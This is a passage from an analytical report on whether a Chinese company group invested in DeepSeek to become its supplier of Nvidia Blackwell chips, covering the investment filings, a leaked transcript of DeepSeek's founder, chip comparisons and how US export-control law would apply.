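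Lettall itself disclosed its investment in Monolith's fund. According to its first filing on the subject, its board approved the 95 million yuan on September 24, 2026. DeepSeek was still raising money at the time. The fund had collected 7.52 billion yuan by October 21, with 1.2633% coming from Lettall, according to the company's second filing. 东方财富网's *砺思资本旗下75.2亿元基金完成募集 利通电子等多家上市公司参投* (2026) reported the same sums that day. All of this was public three weeks before The Information's story.

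The second filing doesn't mention DeepSeek, and the first describes the fund as investing in unlisted AI companies at an early or middle stage. In practice it can hardly have invested in anything else. The fund's share of the platform cost about 7.5 billion yuan, which leaves only around 20 million of the 7.52 billion for fees and everything else. Lettall's share of DeepSeek is then:

1.2633% × 7.174% × 17.265% ≈ 0.016%

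That is about one part in 6,400, and Lettall supplied less than a thousandth of the money in the round.

### How well Lettall fits the report

Lettall fits The Information's account because it invested at the right time and in the right round, and it owns the company at the centre of the Litong group. Lettall told shareholders that it wanted to find new opportunities connected with its AI computing business and to prepare for later business and technical cooperation. Companies often write this sort of thing in filings, though Kairun described its own DeepSeek stake as purely financial. Lettall's statement is the nearest thing in the public record to the reported aim of getting closer to DeepSeek, but it contains no promise of chips.

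The link to Alice Huang is weaker. The family and business ties Reuters found are to Century Litong, Lettall's subsidiary. A parent company can invest its own money without consulting or telling the people around a subsidiary. Lettall said the 95 million yuan came from its own funds, and neither filing mentions Alice Huang, so her circle may have had nothing to do with the decision. But if The Information counts Lettall as part of her network because it owns Century Litong, its claim that her network invested is correct in that loose sense.

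The stake would also have done little to help Lettall win DeepSeek's business. Monolith's side has the exclusive right to run the fund, so Lettall has no say in running it, and the fund has no vote in DeepSeek. To build a closer relationship, Lettall would have had to talk to DeepSeek directly. DeepSeek may have known who Lettall was, because it screened the names of proposed investors and turned down one that several fund managers wanted. Whether Lettall was screened is not public.

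Other companies may also have invested, since The Information wrote about "companies" and Lettall is only one. They could be in any of the other funds, or among the holders of the remaining 98.6% of Monolith's fund, whom Lettall's filing groups as "other investors". They could also have used proxies, as Kang Wei reportedly did elsewhere.

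## Why would DeepSeek want Blackwell chips from an investor?

DeepSeek has more money than it can easily spend on chips. According to a leaked transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that spending 20 billion yuan on computing that year would be an outstanding result for his purchasing staff. By the end of October, DeepSeek had raised about 155 billion yuan in two rounds. An investor who could deliver Blackwell chips would therefore be useful to DeepSeek even if the investor's cash made no difference.

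### The leaked transcript

Liang spoke at a four-hour online meeting on May 20, 2026, while DeepSeek was raising its first funding round. The host asked the audience not to record the meeting or share sensitive details such as the number of chips. In July, a purported transcript spread on the Chinese internet as a PDF.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek is known to have confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li reported the pause in fundraising on July 25, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer their questions. The consultancy Momentum Works translated part of it as The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* and noted that Liang had not confirmed the recording. Despite its title, that version leaves out most of what he reportedly said about chips. *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter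 on Chinese technology, covers some of those passages and treats the document as real.

The transcript is probably real. Liang's reported frustration over the leak suggests he recognised at least some of the remarks as his own. The text also has the kind of mistakes that speech-recognition software makes. One investor asks about reaching the level of "Office" and "MIS", probably mistranscriptions of Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models, although The Low Down takes "MIS" to be a DeepSeek training tool. A forger is unlikely to have invented errors like these, but they also mean any word or number in the transcript could be wrong.

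### Training and serving

Training a large model occupies thousands of connected chips in one place for weeks or months, and researchers also need those chips for the smaller experiments they run beforehand.

Serving the finished model to users is easier to spread out, because a company can run separate copies in different buildings or on different makes of chip. Answering a prompt starts with prefill, in which the chips read the whole prompt at once and do a lot of calculation. The chips then produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, fetching the model's numbers from memory again for each one. This second stage, called decoding, depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, explained in a 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

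DeepSeek designs its models to need fewer chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, describes two ways of compressing the information that a model uses when processing a long text. V4 also keeps the "mixture of experts" design of earlier DeepSeek models, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The numbers in that part are called activated parameters, and how many there are largely determines how much calculation each token needs.

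Liang used activated parameters to describe how far behind DeepSeek was. He estimated that the largest American models activate about 800 billion and the largest Chinese ones only tens of billions. To train a model as large as the American ones, DeepSeek would need about 50,000 GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950, not counting the experiments beforehand. In May it had computing power equal to about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Since an Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, 200,000 of them would equal about 100,000 H100s, or five times what DeepSeek had.

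He was less worried about having enough chips to serve models to customers. He said DeepSeek could earn more from its models with more chips, but customer demand, not computing power, would eventually limit that business. He attributed nearly all of the gap with American developers to computing power. He thought even the talent gap came from it, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and so learn less.

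### "Noncompliant" chips

Liang said that DeepSeek was buying every chip it could get at a reasonable price, and that most of the machines due in the following months were Nvidia's. He would happily have spent the whole first round on chips within six months, but there weren't enough for sale.

Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, so DeepSeek's allocation is just over 1% of that. Bigger internet companies got more, and ChinaTalk assumes these were ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to help a Chinese alternative to Nvidia develop.

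Liang did not say which rules he meant by "noncompliant." US export controls are the obvious candidate, since he had been describing how hard it was to buy Nvidia chips in China, but China's government also pressures companies to buy Chinese chips. He also didn't say whether DeepSeek had already bought noncompliant chips, or whether he meant Blackwell chips. Elsewhere in the meeting he said that B200s, which are Blackwell chips, would be worth buying in any quantity.

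The remark fits The Information's report of December 10, 2025, which cited six people with knowledge of the matter as saying that DeepSeek was already using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia dismissed the alleged smuggling scheme, and it could be right about that even if DeepSeek got the chips another way.

The numbers in the two accounts are only just compatible. Liang said that most of DeepSeek's 20,000 Hopper-equivalents had arrived in the previous month or two, so it had fewer than 10,000 at the start of 2026. By Nvidia's published specifications, a Blackwell B300 calculates a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so 4,000 of them would match about 9,000 H100s, nearly all the computing power DeepSeek had at the time. If The Information was right, DeepSeek depended heavily on Blackwell before it raised any outside money.

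The chips' location also matters, because a Chinese company can rent Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, which US rules treat differently from exporting chips to China. Evidence that DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwell chips would therefore not by itself show smuggling. The Information's six sources also claimed that the chips were in China.

### DeepSeek's options in late 2026

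The table compares the chips DeepSeek might use. Speed is in petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second) at 8-bit precision, a compact number format that DeepSeek has used for training. The Huawei figures come from Epoch AI and the others from Nvidia's published specifications. CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent.

| Option | Speed per chip | Memory | Software | Legal risk |
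|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 petaflop | 144 GB, read at 4 TB a second | CANN, much less mature | Low inside China |
| Nvidia H200, with a licence | About 2 petaflops | 141 GB, read at 4.8 TB a second | CUDA | Low, but both governments have to allow the sale |
| Nvidia chips rented abroad | Up to about 4.5 petaflops | Up to 288 GB, read at 8 TB a second | CUDA | Depends on the owner, the place and the use |
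| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) inside China | About 4.5 petaflops | 288 GB, read at 8 TB a second | CUDA | High without a licence |

Liang thought that four Ascend 950s could replace one GB300 and that Huawei was two years behind. Epoch AI puts the ratio at 6.75 to one and the lag at about four years. Most of the difference comes from what they measured. Epoch AI's ratio is for 4-bit precision, where Blackwell is especially strong. At 8-bit precision, the ratio in the table is about 4.5 to one, close to Liang's figure. Liang also counted the years between the launches of complete systems that can do the same jobs, however many chips they take. Epoch AI compared single chips, and the Ascend 950 is half as fast as one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

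Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's racks. But Huawei can't make nearly enough chips, mainly because China produces so little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

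Many of Huawei's chips are also a poor fit for training. About half of the 2026 output is the 950PR, which has slower memory and was designed for prefill. The 950DT has faster memory but was not due until the fourth quarter, and Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 this year. Liang's 200,000 chips would be nearly two-thirds of those. The schedule matches The Information's September 2026 story *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, which reported that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. He also told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a major priority.

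Software may turn out to be the smaller problem. DeepSeek's engineers use a programming language called TileLang, which makes it easier to rewrite Nvidia code for other chips. Liang put the loss of speed at 1 to 2% and thought people would stop worrying about Huawei's software within a year. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training the V4 models on a large Huawei system, gives his optimism some support. But post-training, which teaches an existing model to follow instructions and solve problems, usually takes much less computing than the initial training, so success there would be only weak evidence that Huawei's machines can train a large new model from scratch.

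The H200 would be a better training chip than anything Huawei sells, and DeepSeek's engineers already know how to program it. But a US licence isn't enough, because Beijing must also let the chip in. The United States had approved some sales by mid-2026, but Nvidia still expected no revenue from them, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. According to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive had told investors to expect nothing, and his trip to China with President Trump had produced no sign that Beijing would allow the H200.

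Renting abroad gives a developer Blackwell's speed without having to move hardware. Alice Huang's circle has experience with such rentals, since Megaspeed's largest client was reportedly Alibaba. But a tenant can suddenly lose access if the rules change or the owner gets into trouble, and it has to put its unreleased models on someone else's machines. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had built all of its own clusters and would certainly build large ones in future.

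On purely technical grounds, Blackwell chips inside China would suit DeepSeek best. They would matter most for training, because Huawei's chips are much more competitive at decoding than at training. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a Huawei 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, a dollar buys about 3.4 times as much 4-bit compute from Nvidia but the same memory bandwidth from either company. A developer with a limited supply of Blackwell chips would sensibly keep them for training and use Huawei chips for some of the serving.

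### What each side could gain

DeepSeek could afford to pay a supplier well above the normal price. Liang said it priced its API, the service through which other companies pay to use its models, so that new equipment would earn back its cost in about ten months. He thought an Nvidia chip should last five years. A chip that stayed busy that long at steady prices would bring in about six times what it cost, before electricity and staff. Even at double the normal price, a machine would earn back its cost in about 20 months. Liang said he was willing to pay some premium.

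A customer like that would be valuable to the Litong group, whose business includes renting out servers. Servers lose value quickly and earn nothing when idle, so a tenant that wants every chip it can get removes much of the risk. Century Litong has used lease financing for its servers, and a long contract with DeepSeek would probably make lenders more willing to finance the next batch. The shares would also be a modest hedge, because if DeepSeek moved to Huawei's chips, the group would lose orders but still own part of a company that no longer depended on scarce American hardware.

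A supplier that had invested in DeepSeek would have some stake in its success, and so a reason to deliver on time and not sell the machines to a last-minute higher bidder. That incentive would be weak if the stake were as small as Lettall's 95 million yuan. Four thousand B300s cost about $160 million at the assumed price, so even a modest profit on one such order could exceed the supplier's whole investment.

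Shares may have been more useful to DeepSeek as a favour it could trade. Investors had wanted to put twice as much into the first round as DeepSeek accepted, and it turned some away in the second. Blackwell chips were also scarce in China. DeepSeek could have gained priority for chips by letting a supplier into the round, while giving up almost nothing. This seems the most plausible reason to link the investment to the chip supply, though there is no public evidence that DeepSeek offered such a trade.

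The investment counts against a plan to supply smuggled chips, because it created records that anyone who meant to sell restricted hardware quietly would have good reason to avoid. Lettall announced its investment in Monolith's fund to the stock market, which made it easier to connect Lettall to the round than if it had simply sold DeepSeek some servers. This argument is weaker if the group meant to rent out chips abroad, or if the people who approved the investment didn't know about any promise.

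### A small investor among large ones

DeepSeek didn't need the money. According to ChainCatcher, a Chinese technology news site, it first asked for at least 3 billion yuan from each investor in the first round, and lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion only after venture capital firms asked to split the sum among several funds. Very few funds in China could put 3 billion yuan into a single deal. Lettall contributed about a sixteenth of the lower minimum. That money would buy roughly 350 B300s, or five racks, while Liang's 50,000 GB300s would fill nearly 700 racks.

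DeepSeek didn't obviously need a small company's data centres either. Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom, which all run large cloud businesses, invested in the second round. They can offer buildings, electricity, credit and Chinese chips on a scale the Litong group can't match.

Blackwell chips inside China may be the exception. A company as visible as Tencent has a lot to lose if Washington punishes it for breaking export rules, and Liang's remark about noncompliant chips implies that the big internet companies were less free to buy them than DeepSeek was. A small firm with less foreign business might accept a risk that Tencent would refuse. The Business Times reported that the Blackwell hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, included a GB300 NVL72 rack. But the rack's 72 chips would add little to the several thousand that DeepSeek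 reportedly had a year ago.

This explains why DeepSeek might buy from a small supplier, but not why it would have to let one invest. DeepSeek was already receiving large deliveries of Nvidia machines in the spring of 2026, months before the second round began, so it evidently had sellers who didn't need a place in that round. Lettall invested through a fund alongside a video site and a drinks chain, which would be an odd route if DeepSeek was courting it for its chips. If the Litong investor was Lettall, it probably wanted DeepSeek as a customer much more than DeepSeek wanted its money.

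## Would supplying Blackwell chips to DeepSeek break US law?

Supplying Blackwell chips to DeepSeek in China would break US law unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had licensed it, and BIS refuses such licences by default. A Chinese company does not break US law by buying shares in DeepSeek. Promising to supply the chips could be a crime even if none were delivered, but only if the people involved agreed to supply them illegally. When the second funding round closed in October 2026, it was probably still possible to offer DeepSeek the use of Blackwell chips without breaking any rule.

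### How a chip comes under control

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (how many binary digits the numbers have). Most AI chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so the two formats often give the same TPP. When formats give different results, the highest counts.

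The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold at 4,800. A chip that scores as little as 1,600 is also controlled if its performance is high enough relative to its area, which stops buyers from getting around the rule with large numbers of small, efficient chips. Servers and racks that contain controlled chips need a licence too.

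Nvidia often advertises speeds that assume a chip can skip half of its calculations because they involve zeros. The rules exclude that speedup. Without it, Nvidia's published figure for the H200 is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The table gives the same calculation for two Blackwell chips and for the MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD.

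| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | about 2,615 | 8 | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | 8 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | about 13,500 | 4 | about 54,000 | about 8,000 GB/s |

### Why the H200 could get a licence

All four chips need a licence for China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant could give a strong reason not to. The BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with both a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The B200 and B300 fail both limits. The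 MI325X meets them so narrowly that officials probably decided which chips to include before setting the limits.

The change carried out a decision that President Trump had announced on December 8, 2025, to allow H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". That argument could also apply to Blackwell chips, but the administration excluded them because it wanted to keep a lead in AI hardware, and it used the two numerical limits to set the cutoff.

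Nvidia also sells much slower workstation cards under the Blackwell name, and some of those would fall within the limits. But they would be of little use for training a large model, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have wanted them.

Even an H200 gets the easier review only if the exporter meets a long list of conditions:

- China can receive at most half as much computing power, in any one product, as customers in the United States have received.
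- The exports can't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent US laboratory has to test samples from every shipment, in the United States.
- The chips can't go to military users, and the buyer has to screen its own customers.
- The exporter has to name any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Under these conditions, Century Litong could in principle have legally bought licensed H200s, which are weaker than Blackwell chips, and rented them to DeepSeek, as long as the exporter named DeepSeek in the licence application. But a company that rents out licensed chips must ensure that its customers don't pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to download.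 On a plain reading, DeepSeek would need permission from BIS each time it released a model trained on those chips.

### What a person has to know

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction for an unlicensed shipment, even if the company made an honest mistake. Criminal cases are harder to prove because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires prosecutors to show that a person acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing the conduct was illegal. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison for each violation.

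A separate rule applies even to people far down the supply chain. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, lend, finance, transport, use or service a controlled item if they know that somebody has broken the export rules with it, or is about to. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a person deliberately avoided finding out. A data centre manager who avoided asking where Blackwell chips came from could therefore still be treated as having known about a violation.

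### Shipping chips to China

Nvidia needs a licence to send Blackwell chips to China and is liable if it sends them without one.

A foreign buyer that sends Blackwell chips on to China is re-exporting them and needs a US licence. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but US rules cover foreign-made chips produced with American technology or software, and they still apply after the chips are sold. The 2026 policy doesn't help the buyer even with H200s. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the policy applies only to exports from the United States, so re-exports still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia would share liability if it knew of the buyer's plan or ignored clear signs of it. If the buyer deceived Nvidia, only the buyer would be at fault.

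The original sale to the foreign buyer may also have needed a licence. Since November 2023, sellers have needed one to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the company itself is in Singapore. Some exporters doubted that this requirement still applied after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that had partly replaced it. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* also interprets the guidance to mean that the requirement never lapsed.

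The answer is less clear when a Chinese citizen owns the company through an offshore firm. Megaspeed's sole owner in 2023 was a British Virgin Islands company belonging to Alice Huang. The test depends on where a company and its parent have their headquarters, not on the owner's citizenship. Megaspeed's lawyers could say that its headquarters was in Singapore and its parent's was in the British Virgin Islands. BIS could answer that a company's headquarters is wherever people run it from. That argument would depend more on emails and travel records than on the share register.

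Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries unless the customer is American-owned, so the point now matters less for new sales.

### Reselling or leasing chips inside China

US law also covers transfers of chips within China. These in-country transfers need a licence when the chip goes to a new end user, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A Chinese company that legally imported H200s therefore couldn't sell them to DeepSeek without a licence.

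A seller of Blackwell chips would have an even bigger problem, because the controls predate the whole generation and BIS is not known to have licensed any of the data-centre models for China. Individual licences are confidential, so there could be exceptions. But anyone in the trade would know that a B300 for sale in Shanghai had very probably arrived illegally, and that is enough to count as knowledge. The seller, the buyer, a leasing company that financed the machine and an engineer who maintained it could all be liable. The same question applies to the Blackwell rack that The Business Times reported at the Yangtze River Delta Project. Nvidia would break the rules if it repaired such a rack knowing how it got there.

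If Century Litong leased racks to DeepSeek and handed over control of them, the end user would change, much as in a sale. If it kept the machines and let DeepSeek log in, it could argue that no chips had moved. Older BIS opinions on cloud computing gave that argument some support. It wouldn't help if the chips were smuggled, because the ban on using or lending smuggled chips applies even if they stay where they are.

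### Renting chips abroad

The biggest legal change in 2026 concerned remote use. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian data centre could therefore let a Chinese company train models on chips that nobody could legally ship to the company.

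The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows this freedom. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total of 12 million TPP across all the chips involved.

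At 54,000 each, about 220 B300s reach that threshold, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A Chinese start-up could still rent a single rack for experiments. The 50,000 GB300s in Liang Wenfeng's estimate come to more than 200 times the threshold. Splitting the work between buildings wouldn't help much, because the rule counts data centres that share workloads as one system. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use, which helps a company like Alibaba but not DeepSeek.

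Whoever supplies the chips must get a licence, and so must a data centre that starts serving large Chinese customers after it already has them. As a tenant, DeepSeek wouldn't have to apply, but it could still be liable if it helped a landlord hide who was using the machines. BIS reviews these applications case by case, so DeepSeek would have a better chance of legally renting Blackwell chips abroad than of legally receiving them in China.

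Lawyers disagree most about deals that predate the rule. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This penalty is odd because it would restrict their future purchases without declaring the existing service illegal. But BIS also made statements about the legality of past deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". If BIS is right, some companies that relied on its older opinions may already have broken the law. No court is known to have ruled on this.

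### Buying the shares

Export controls restrict goods, software and technology, so they don't cover buying a share in DeepSeek. Even the Entity List doesn't stop anyone from owning part of a company named on it. The US Treasury does restrict some investments in Chinese AI developers, but its rules apply to Americans and the foreign companies they control, and the reported investors are Chinese.

The ban on financing illegal shipments comes closest to an exception. A prosecutor might argue that an investor who knew DeepSeek would spend the money on smuggled chips had financed them. That argument would be weak against an ordinary shareholder, because the ban concerns particular items and DeepSeek mixes its investors' money with its other money. It would be especially weak against Lettall, whose 95 million yuan went into a partnership without votes, through a fund that Lettall doesn't run. The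 argument would be much stronger against someone who had paid for a specific batch of chips and called the payment an investment.

### Making the promise

The Export Control Reform Act sets the same penalties for attempts and conspiracies as for completed violations, so promising the chips could be a crime even if the group never had any to sell.

A conspiracy requires at least two people to agree to do something illegal. If a manager at a supplier told DeepSeek that he would put B300s in its Chinese data centre, and DeepSeek accepted, prosecutors could charge both sides with conspiracy if they knew there would be no licence. If the manager only said that his firm knew people at Nvidia and hoped to be useful, prosecutors would have nothing to charge. The phrase "meant to" in The Information's summary could describe either conversation.

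Under the general federal conspiracy law, someone must also take a step towards carrying out the plan, though the step itself can be legal. Buying DeepSeek shares could count if the buyer did it to advance an agreement to supply smuggled chips. The export law has its own conspiracy offence, which doesn't mention a step. In *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a money-laundering law with the same omission didn't require one, so prosecutors would probably argue the same about the export law.

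One person acting alone can attempt an illegal export, but has to do more than talk about it. Paying a deposit on racks or setting up a shell company to receive them might be enough. Telling a customer that chips are on the way usually wouldn't be enough if the speaker had done nothing to get them. A salesman who lied about having chips might have defrauded DeepSeek, but he wouldn't have attempted an export.

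Whether the promise involved breaking the law could depend heavily on when it was made. The remote access rule took effect about three weeks after The Information reported the final size of the round. Until then, according to BIS's published opinions, a data centre outside China could rent Blackwell chips to DeepSeek in any quantity, so the Litong group could have promised to arrange this without promising to break the law.

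The group couldn't easily have owned the machines, however. Its main companies have their headquarters in China, so a seller would have needed a licence to supply them with Blackwell chips even in Malaysia. The group would have had to act as a broker for a foreign owner, or rent the machines and sublet them. "Supplier of Blackwell chips" more naturally suggests installing the machines in China, but either arrangement would be close to Alice Huang's earlier business at Megaspeed. If the group did this now on the scale that DeepSeek needs, the foreign owner would need a licence.

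### How far US law reaches into China

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the controls apply to foreign people as well as Americans, and to transfers within a foreign country. American courts generally assume that a US law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as it did here. China has long objected to the US applying its laws abroad in this way, but that objection wouldn't be a defence in an American court.

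A defendant could more easily contest a prosecution over a deal that had almost no connection to the United States. If one Shanghai company sold another a chip that was made in Taiwan and already in China, the main American link would be the technology behind the chip. Some US appeals courts consider a prosecution fair only if the foreign defendant's conduct has a real connection to the United States. Prosecutors would probably say that evading an American export rule is enough of a connection. Emails to Nvidia, payments in dollars or a false statement to an American seller would make their case much easier to prove.

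Getting a defendant into court may be the harder part. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law bars the government from extraditing its own citizens. Alice Huang was reportedly living in Beijing in November. A defendant living in China is fairly safe there but risks arrest in any country that extradites to the United States.

The US government can act against companies without a trial. BIS can ban a company that breaks the rules from dealing in controlled American goods, and it can put a company on the Entity List with less evidence than a prosecutor needs. When it listed Megaspeed in November, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not have to prove that any had happened (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Losing access to Nvidia would hurt Century Litong badly, but it would matter less to a company that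 already relied on smugglers.

### What Chinese law and policy say

A trader who brought Blackwell racks into China under a false customs description could be breaking Chinese smuggling law as well as US law. DeepSeek would not necessarily be breaking Chinese law if it later bought those racks from a local dealer, because China does not forbid companies to use a chip just because the United States has restricted it.

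Beijing has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips even over Nvidia models that Washington allows. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted on the day BIS published its new policy that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said China was rejecting the H200. Reuters had reported in November 2025 that Beijing was telling data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Such a policy might cause trouble for the Litong group, since firms around it reportedly received so much state money. DeepSeek also has state investors, but it isn't clear that a minority stake would bring its data centres under the policy.

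Switching to Huawei chips wouldn't free DeepSeek from US law. BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risks violating American export controls, with penalties that include prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS reasons that Huawei probably had the chips made with American technology and without a licence, so anyone who knowingly uses them is handling an illegal product. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning could be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. A Chinese developer that refused Ascend chips because of the American warning could therefore face legal trouble in China. BIS is not known to have punished any company in China for using the chips.

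## Had the Litong group handled Blackwell chips?

No public record shows a Litong group company owning Blackwell chips in China or delivering them to anyone there. The group reportedly helped move huge numbers of Nvidia's older H100s and H200s. Two other companies listed Blackwell equipment at a Shanghai data centre where Century Litong has rented out servers, and Megaspeed's internal records include large Blackwell orders in Southeast Asia.

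### 240,000 chips

The biggest claim about the group's record comes from The Information, whose investigation, published around November 10, 2026, found that a network of companies centred on Century Litong had helped bring some 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China since 2023. Most were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*, and some went into data centres serving Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions, and Tencent says it has never done business with Megaspeed.

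The Information wrote in its summary that the rapport between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang "facilitated the shipment" of the chips. That could include orders that the group only helped to arrange, and that other firms paid for and carried out. "Mostly" also means that some of the chips could have been Blackwells, though those could equally have been weaker models. If Blackwells made up 5% of the total, that would be 12,000 chips, more than DeepSeek reportedly had.

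Dividing the value by the number gives $31,250 per chip. Other deals suggest what such chips cost:

- In an American smuggling case, a defendant admitted agreeing to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million, or roughly $23,000 each. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme.
- The Chinese company Sharetronic disclosed 308 servers, most of them with H100s or H200s, that cost about $92 million in May and June 2025, according to Particle News' *shenzhen ai firm discloses 92 million in servers with banned nvidia chips*. If each held eight chips, the usual number, that is about $37,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Sharetronic says it bought them through legal channels.

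The Information's figure of $7.5 billion falls between the American and Chinese prices, so it is probably closer to what the network's companies paid for the chips than to what Chinese customers paid. At Sharetronic's price, 240,000 chips would have sold for about $9 billion. The difference would leave the middlemen roughly $1.5 billion before their costs.

This comparison is rough because prices changed a lot over three years, and it isn't clear whether the $7.5 billion includes servers as well as chips. "At least" also means the true value could be higher. And if The Information's reporters calculated one number from the other using a typical price, the average is just the price they assumed.

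### Totals that count different things

Several other totals are in circulation, and none of them measures quite the same thing.

The oldest figure, $2 billion, comes from the New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought that much Nvidia hardware in about a year from June 2024. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, possibly for Chinese customers to use remotely, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The figure therefore counts purchases, although Tom's Hardware later described it as the value of chips that Megaspeed was accused of smuggling. The New York Times also reported that Americans visiting Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in their boxes. This was suspicious because the orders could have been awaiting shipment elsewhere, but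 they could also have been in storage for an unfinished data centre.

Customs data for a longer period gives a larger total. Megaspeed imported more than 136,000 Nvidia chips worth over $4.6 billion from 2023 to late 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). That is about $34,000 per chip. This is close to the average in The Information's figures, which is another sign that the $7.5 billion reflects import prices.

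The newest and largest total comes from internal documents that Reuters reported on December 1, 2026, in which Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion of contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne carried the story as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the sum in Singapore dollars. The documents cover 110 contract approvals, including equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans. The total could therefore count the same machine twice, once when a customer pays a deposit on it and again when Megaspeed orders it from a supplier.

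| Total | What it counts | Period | Does it show chips entering China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Hardware that Megaspeed bought | About a year from June 2024 | No |
| Over $4.6 billion | 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported | 2023 to late 2025 | No |
| At least $7.5 billion | 240,000 chips linked to the wider network | Since 2023 | Yes, according to The Information |
| $13.3 billion | Contracts in Megaspeed's records | 2024 and 2025 | No |

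These totals overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake. The $2 billion of purchases, for example, probably makes up a large part of the $4.6 billion of imports.

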